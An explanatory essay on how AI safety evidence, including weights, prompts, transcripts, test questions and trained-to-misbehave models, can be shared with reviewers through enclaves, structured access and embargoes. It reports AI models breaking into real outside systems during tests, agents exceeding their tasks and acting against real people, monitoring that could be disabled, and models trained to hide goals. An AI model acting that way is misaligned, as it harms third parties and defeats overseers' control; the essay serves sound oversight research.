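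| A 300-word prompt | 2 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds | Yes |

A cap on outgoing traffic helps protect large weights because they take a long time to send. In May 2025 Anthropic described preliminary caps on the systems that hold its weights, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. A thief using 1% of a 10-megabit line to avoid notice would need two and a half years to remove a terabyte, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. The cap protects small models much less. Someone could also carry a terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive, so the company has to control physical access to the machines as well.

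A cap on outgoing traffic would not slow the leak of a prompt, because a prompt is so small. Federal research centres stop researchers from taking their notes home, which works because nobody can memorise 5,000 payrolls. A reader can remember what a prompt says, so the main protection is to let very few people read it and to choose them carefully.

Code and training recipes lie in between. A company's full code may run to thousands of files, but a competitor may need only the idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the know-how behind AI systems is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can pass some of it on. A specialist who heard over lunch that DeepSeek had trained R1 by rewarding correct final answers could start work without seeing any of the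 code.

### Transcripts have no minimum cell size

A census officer can reject a figure because it covers only two bakeries, but no similar count can show whether a transcript of a model explaining something dangerous is safe to release. A reviewer would have to know the subject well enough to recognise the step that beginners get wrong and to judge what a reader could add from public sources. Deleting names and numbers, which would protect a bakery, may leave a dangerous procedure intact. A method is even harder to redact, because the hazard may be the general approach rather than any particular passage.

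Companies therefore rely on judgement. Anthropic planned to show some outside reviewers the text it had redacted from its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. This is a useful check, but two competent reviewers are more likely to disagree about a cut than about whether a table cell covers fewer than three firms.

Withholding transcripts makes outside scrutiny harder. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that full transcripts of a company's internal tests help outsiders spot faulty methods and misleading results, but warn that the transcripts may contain details about pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards.

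There can also be far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet during tests and other work. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to review them. Software can check outputs on this scale, but outsiders then have to trust the software.

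Anthropic had found cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and was looking for more. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Unlike census records, a model that can act on its own can reach outside an enclave that is misconfigured, so an enclave for testing one has to contain the model as well as the reviewer.

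### Repeating the test

At a federal research centre, a second approved researcher can rerun an economist's code on the archived files. Checking a claim about an AI model may require the working model, a lot of computing power and permission to run tests that the first reviewer didn't think of. Just loading a terabyte of weights would take 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

A critic who can run only a few tests may be unable to confirm or refute an earlier result. The reviewer of the payment assistant saw 36 failures in 400 conversations, which suggests a true failure rate between about 7% and 12%. If the company lets a critic hold only 40 conversations and four of them fail, the true rate could be between about 4% and 23%, a range too wide to show whether the original figure was right.

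Outside evaluators are often short of time too. According to Charnock and colleagues, they had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, reviewers can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

A sceptic who tries to check a result a year later may find that the company has retired the model. Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to keep access to the same version after newer ones replace it, so that others can replicate the results. Storing an old model is cheap, but setting aside enough chips to run it is expensive, and a company with paying customers waiting for those chips has little reason to reserve them.

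### The host's interests and the penalty for leaking

Unlike the Census Bureau, an AI company has a direct interest in what reviewers find. It also chooses the reviewers and often runs the computers they use. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes how, in September 2026, Anthropic reportedly denied the UK AI Security Institute access to the model before release but gave access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute had examined the original Mythos in April and published a warning about its hacking abilities within a week, according to CEPA, a think tank.

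Anthropic may have had a good reason, but reviewers who depend on companies for access, as METR does, will notice that a company can leave them out next time.

The penalties for leaks are also weaker. An economist who discloses census records can go to prison, while an AI reviewer usually signs a nondisclosure agreement, so the company can sue or end the reviewer's access. Stealing weights may be a crime under trade-secret law. Repeating a dangerous prompt to a friend is easier and may only break a contract, so the law deters it less.

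### Looking inside without taking a copy

Enclaves can still work for weights because reviewers can do most of what they want with a model without holding a copy. In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane argued for this approach, called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model and lets others use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three degrees of access.

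| Access | What the reviewer gets | What it can reveal | What might leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning or a version that doesn't refuse | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Prompts that work |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data | Rare behaviour, and abilities that safety training has suppressed | Clues to the model's design, and data that removes its safeguards |
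| White-box | All the internal calculations, and full control over fine-tuning | Hidden abilities and behaviour that questions alone miss | Enough, in some cases, to reconstruct parts of the model |

Suppose the payment assistant sends money to a stranger once in 1,000 conversations. With a million such conversations a day, it would make 1,000 wrongful payments daily. A black-box reviewer who holds 400 conversations has a 67% chance of seeing no failures. A grey-box reviewer can look up the probability that the assistant's next words will approve the payment, and may notice the 0.1% chance without waiting for a failure.

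Reviewers can have white-box access without being given the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they could work through an API or on the company's premises. The data used to remove a model's safeguards is harder to contain, because it may be a small file that a reviewer brought along or wrote during the test.

Anthropic found that deeper access made government testers more effective at finding weaknesses, and the UK institute said that access to non-public tools and details of safeguards helped its testing. But both had reasons to praise their collaboration, and neither account compares tests of the same model with less and more access.

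*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven security risks of outside review. A traffic cap helps with model theft, but not with leaked methods for bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure or stolen logins. The paper bases its severity ratings for each risk on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not on counts of incidents. Google supported the project.

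### Testing a model that the tester can't see

Developers guard weights partly because they are expensive to train. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data for its next model, which could then score well without being any safer.

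Sealed hardware like that in the *Attestable Audits* prototype could protect both. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, using the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of the 28-minute session. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

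In August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the procedure, which uses attested hardware:

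1. The enclave produces a signed list of hashes that identify the software it is running.
2. Both sides check the signature and the hashes before sending anything secret.
3. Google sends its weights and AVERI sends its prompts, both encrypted.
4. Each side approves the code. Either may hide parts of its own code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
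5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results and shuts down.

AVERI never saw the weights, and Google never saw the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. So an enclave can protect a prompt if only software needs to read it during the test. But the enclave didn't protect the prompts from AVERI's own staff, who also decrypted and judged the model's answers to prompts about weapons and cyberattacks, so any hazardous answers reached people outside the enclave.

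The trial also fell short of its design. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Outsiders could not rebuild part of the system software to confirm its hash.

Google's role was a more basic weakness. The enclave's secrecy depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together to break it. In this trial Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave's signature. AVERI had better protection than a promise not to keep its prompts, but it still had to trust the company it was testing. With another company's cloud and an independent verification service, it would need to trust Google much less.

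Trask and colleagues don't report how Gemini scored, so the trial is evidence about confidentiality rather than safety. Their slowdown figure of less than 5% comes from earlier work by Nvidia. The trial's model ran on one chip, but the largest models would need many chips exchanging encrypted messages. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of such messages might reveal proprietary information.

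Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power. Standard procedures would help, and NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that will inform voluntary standards. For now, each new test may need its own negotiation, which would make it hard for a critic to follow up a surprising result quickly.

### How outsiders reached Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to 11 named partners and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software. OpenAI had started a similar programme for defensive security work in February, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. Anthropic's partners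 were there to use Mythos rather than to check claims about it, but as in structured access for reviewers, the safeguard was that approved outsiders could use the model without receiving its weights.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly without approval since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

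The group apparently guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named other models. It had help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. It also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that the access extended further. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, reported three intruders and noted on 28 April that Anthropic had revoked their access. The revocation supports Bloomberg's main claim. It is unclear whether Anthropic's monitoring had detected the group during the two weeks before Bloomberg's story.

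There is no public evidence that the group copied the weights, and it reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, argued that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so somebody was bound to let the wrong person in. He made a weaker argument to Fortune, that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The forum had help from an insider, so its access doesn't show that China had any.

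Keeping the weights in one place did limit the damage. Anthropic could shut the group out, whereas UK Biobank is still asking hundreds of institutions to confirm that they have deleted their copies. But revoking access cannot take back what a user has already saved. Mythos can write working attacks on software, and anyone who had saved one would still have it after Anthropic closed the account.

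## Which arrangement fits which kind of AI safety evidence?

Controlled-access enclaves suit model weights, but other kinds of evidence about AI systems need different handling because a different part of the finding is hazardous.

### Capability scores

A score can usually be public, because it measures how dangerous a model is without explaining how to do anything dangerous. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to test whether AI models could take it over. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Drawing on the technical report, Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Zorz describes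 the techniques only in broad categories, such as protocol analysis and cryptography.

AISI also disclosed what had made the test easier than a real attack. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. A company can use this to plan its defences, while an attacker learns little except that the models are useful. But readers couldn't have deduced the router mistake from the scores if AISI hadn't disclosed it, and only someone with access to the network could look for other mistakes.

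Public scores can still expose problems with an evaluation. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, published success rates by difficulty in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges (17%) than on easy ones (14%). The difficulty labels don't seem to match what models find difficult, though each group may have too few challenges to tell. Readers can spot this pattern from a few percentages, but they need the challenges themselves to find the reason.

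### Test questions

When the evidence is a set of test questions, most of the hazard is in the questions themselves, since both attackers and developers could exploit them. The best arrangement is to describe the test publicly and give the full version to a second tester, or to run it in an enclave that hides the questions from the developer.

AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, is an example. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test as a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI described the network further in a separate paper, and the US standards agency NIST used the same test on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A second tester may notice faults that the first missed, though both will be misled if the network poorly imitates a real company's.

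### Prompts and other ways around safeguards

A prompt that defeats a safeguard is itself hazardous, and so is the method used to find it, if that method works on other models. Developers and a vetted tester should receive both under an embargo, while everyone else receives only the attack's success rates before and after the safeguard is repaired.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a similar finding, that the company's monitoring of AI agents did not cover all of their use and that there were simple ways to disable it. Only the unredacted version described the specific weaknesses, to keep them out of search engines and training data. The concern about training data is unique to AI, since a later model could learn from the public web how to escape its own monitoring.

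A company can often describe a gap in its safeguards in full once it has closed it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same report disclosed that filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had not run on the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had produced about 133 million exchanges there. The setting that disabled the filters had also disabled their logs. A reviewer could confirm that the filters now work, but would need the raw transcripts to learn whether anyone had misused the gap.

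### Transcripts of deception and sabotage

A transcript in which a model disables a monitor or attacks a server may include a usable method. Developers can therefore publish counts and harmless excerpts, such as a model lying about finishing its homework, and let vetted reviewers read the rest. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests revealed "scope violations", in which the model went beyond its task.

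The reviewers should choose which transcripts they read, because they would learn almost nothing about the rest from a sample the company picked. If they pick 300 at random and find no sabotage, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the transcripts contain sabotage they would recognise.

Reviewers who see withheld material should also tell readers, even if only in one sentence, whether it matters to their conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had seen no redacted information that was important to its conclusions.

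In its 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, METR said it had considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts small and justified. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR. METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's verdict depended on, but could not publish the answers.

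Reviewers can only read records that someone kept. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking Anthropic whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. The letter also repeated a question that Anthropic had not addressed in its first reply, about earlier warning signs.

### Models trained to misbehave

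Researchers sometimes train a model to hide a goal or sabotage its work, then check whether their tests detect it. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies biologists study. The danger comes from the weights and the training recipe, and it depends on what the model can do. A small model that secretly prefers blue to red can be released publicly, but a highly capable one that has learned to conceal cyberattacks should stay in an enclave.

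Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses exercises with model organisms to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine the company's safety tests. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report also included results from model organisms. METR's review of that 2025 report lists nonpublic materials, but the models themselves are not among them.

An outsider may need more than the results to judge the tests. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams looked for a goal that colleagues had trained a model to hide. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

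These models can also test the reviewers. A company could put ten models in an enclave, tell a reviewer that five have a hidden goal, and ask which five. A reviewer who guessed would sort all ten correctly once in 252 attempts, on average. Nobody gave the Skipjack panel a test like this, so its approval was hard to interpret. A good result would still not prove that the reviewer could catch a hidden goal that nobody had planted.

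### Weights

Nearly everything dangerous about a model is in its weights, so reviewers should use them through an enclave or an API. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first to a group of testers. So the public learned how dangerous the model might be, and the testers could try those abilities, without anyone receiving a copy of the weights.

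Testers can confirm how the model they are given behaves, but they have to trust that customers get the same version and that the company protects the weights as it claims. In the table of contents of Anthropic's February report, the entry just before the section on how the company secures its weights reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Even a one-line description of the appendix's subject would help readers judge whether the omission matters.

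| Evidence | Where the hazard is | Arrangement that fits | What a reviewer can confirm | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Mostly in their existence, which draws attention | Publish, with the test's limits | That the scores match the records | That the tester disclosed its mistakes |
| Test questions | Artifacts | Public description, full copy to a second tester or an enclave | That the questions are correct and the grading is fair | That the test resembles the real danger |
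| Prompts that defeat safeguards | Artifacts and methods | Embargo, vetted tester, public success rates | That the prompts worked and the repair stops them | That no similar prompt works |
| Transcripts of deception or sabotage | Methods described in some of them | Public counts, with random samples for vetted reviewers | That the company counted and described cases fairly | That the records are complete |
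| Models trained to misbehave | Weights and training recipe | Open release if weak, an enclave if capable | Whether tests catch the planted behaviour | That real misbehaviour would look similar |
| Weights | The whole artifact | Enclave or API, never a copy | What this version can do | That customers get this version and thieves don't |

### A trial with novices

A trial of whether a model helps beginners with dangerous biology produces several of these kinds of evidence, and researchers can run one without making anything dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters off. Four of the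 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to raising it about 2.6-fold.

The result was different on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Because both results are public, anyone can see that the choice of task matters and ask which task better represents the danger.

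The numbers in the next example are invented. A company recruits 100 beginners to attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a dangerous virus. Fifty use its model and the internet, and 15 of them succeed (30%). The other fifty use only the internet, and 6 succeed (12%). The 95% interval for the difference is

0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 50) ≈ 0.18 ± 0.16

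or about 2 to 34 percentage points. The model probably helped, but the trial can't show whether it helped slightly or enormously.

| Who sees it | What they see | Mistakes they could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The plan registered in advance, numbers of successes and dropouts, the interval, and whether safeguards were on | Bad arithmetic, a measure of success chosen afterwards, unfair treatment of dropouts |
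| Two biologists and a statistician, all vetted | Laboratory notes, grading rules, conversations with the model, and how the task relates to the virus | Wrong grades, a filter left on by accident, a task that is too easy |
| Nobody | A corrected guide to making the virus, compiled from the model's best answers | None |

Suppose one person in the model group and eight in the other dropped out, and the company counted them all as failures. A member of the public could leave them out and compare 15 of 49 with 6 of 42. The interval would then start just below zero, so the result depends on how the company treated dropouts. The same choice mattered in the real trial. Hong and colleagues found that 69% of people succeeded at a cell-growing task with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the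 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, and that difference was significant.

The vetted reviewers could find errors that the public cannot see. If they read the laboratory notes and decided that three of the model group's 15 successes were failures, the difference would shrink to 12 points, with an interval from about −3 to 27. They might also find that the trial had understated the danger because somebody forgot to turn off a filter and the model refused half the questions.

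The company should never compile the guide. It would be the most direct evidence of what the model can do, but a single leaked copy could help someone make the virus. Without it, nobody in the trial can check whether success at the harmless task predicts success at the real one. If anyone should test that, it is probably a government laboratory.

### When classification is the better choice

Some evidence can't be checked without state secrets. To grade a model's answers about designing a nuclear weapon, an official has to know which ones are right. Publishing the graded answers would confirm the correct ones for anyone who had been guessing. Even a vetted nonprofit shouldn't have them unless its reviewers have security clearances.

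Classification is also a better defence against a foreign intelligence service. A nonprofit like IBBIS, which vets applicants for the withheld toxin designs, can check a scientist's employer and reasons for asking, but it can't easily discover that a foreign government is paying them. A confidentiality agreement won't deter a spy who can fly home. A government can investigate people's finances and foreign contacts, monitor its networks and prosecute people who leak.

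In other cases only a government can run the test, perhaps because it requires a pathogen that private laboratories are not allowed to keep, or a copy of a military network. Results from a test on the network would reveal its weaknesses as well as the model's abilities.

Government testers make mistakes too. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents given internet access for a cyber test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other laboratories could learn from the published account, whereas a classified programme would have had to decide whether to warn them.

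The best objection to classifying AI evidence is that private companies produce much of it and foreign ones can reproduce it. A government can't ordinarily classify what a company discovers about its own product, and it can't stop a laboratory abroad from running similar tests on a similar model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos, to complete The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says AISI sees such abilities increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in AI, which any capable developer is likely to pursue. In AISI's 2025 tests, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking, and AISI later measured smaller gaps. If a foreign laboratory can repeat a finding in eight months, classifying it for ten years keeps it secret for only eight months and weakens scrutiny for the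 more than nine years that remain.

Those months may still be valuable. NIST found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, in 41 attempts at one set of tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20 successes in 41. AISI cautioned that its measured gaps might not predict how soon open models would match the jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Eight months could be enough to repair a particular weakness. If so, an embargo would provide the same delay with an end date.

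The objection is strong for scores, most prompts and most transcripts, because another laboratory needs only a capable model to produce its own. It is weak for evidence that depends on the government's secrets. For example, a foreign company can ask its model how to design a bomb, but it can't check the answers unless it already knows how to design one.

A government that does classify such a test can keep only the questions, the answers and the mark for each answer secret, much as officials already put the secret part of a document in a classified addendum. It could still publish how many questions the model and its predecessor got right and how often two graders disagreed. Cleared scientists from outside the agency could examine the classified material and publish dissents that reveal none of the answers. The public would then know whether the experts agreed but could not check their conclusions.
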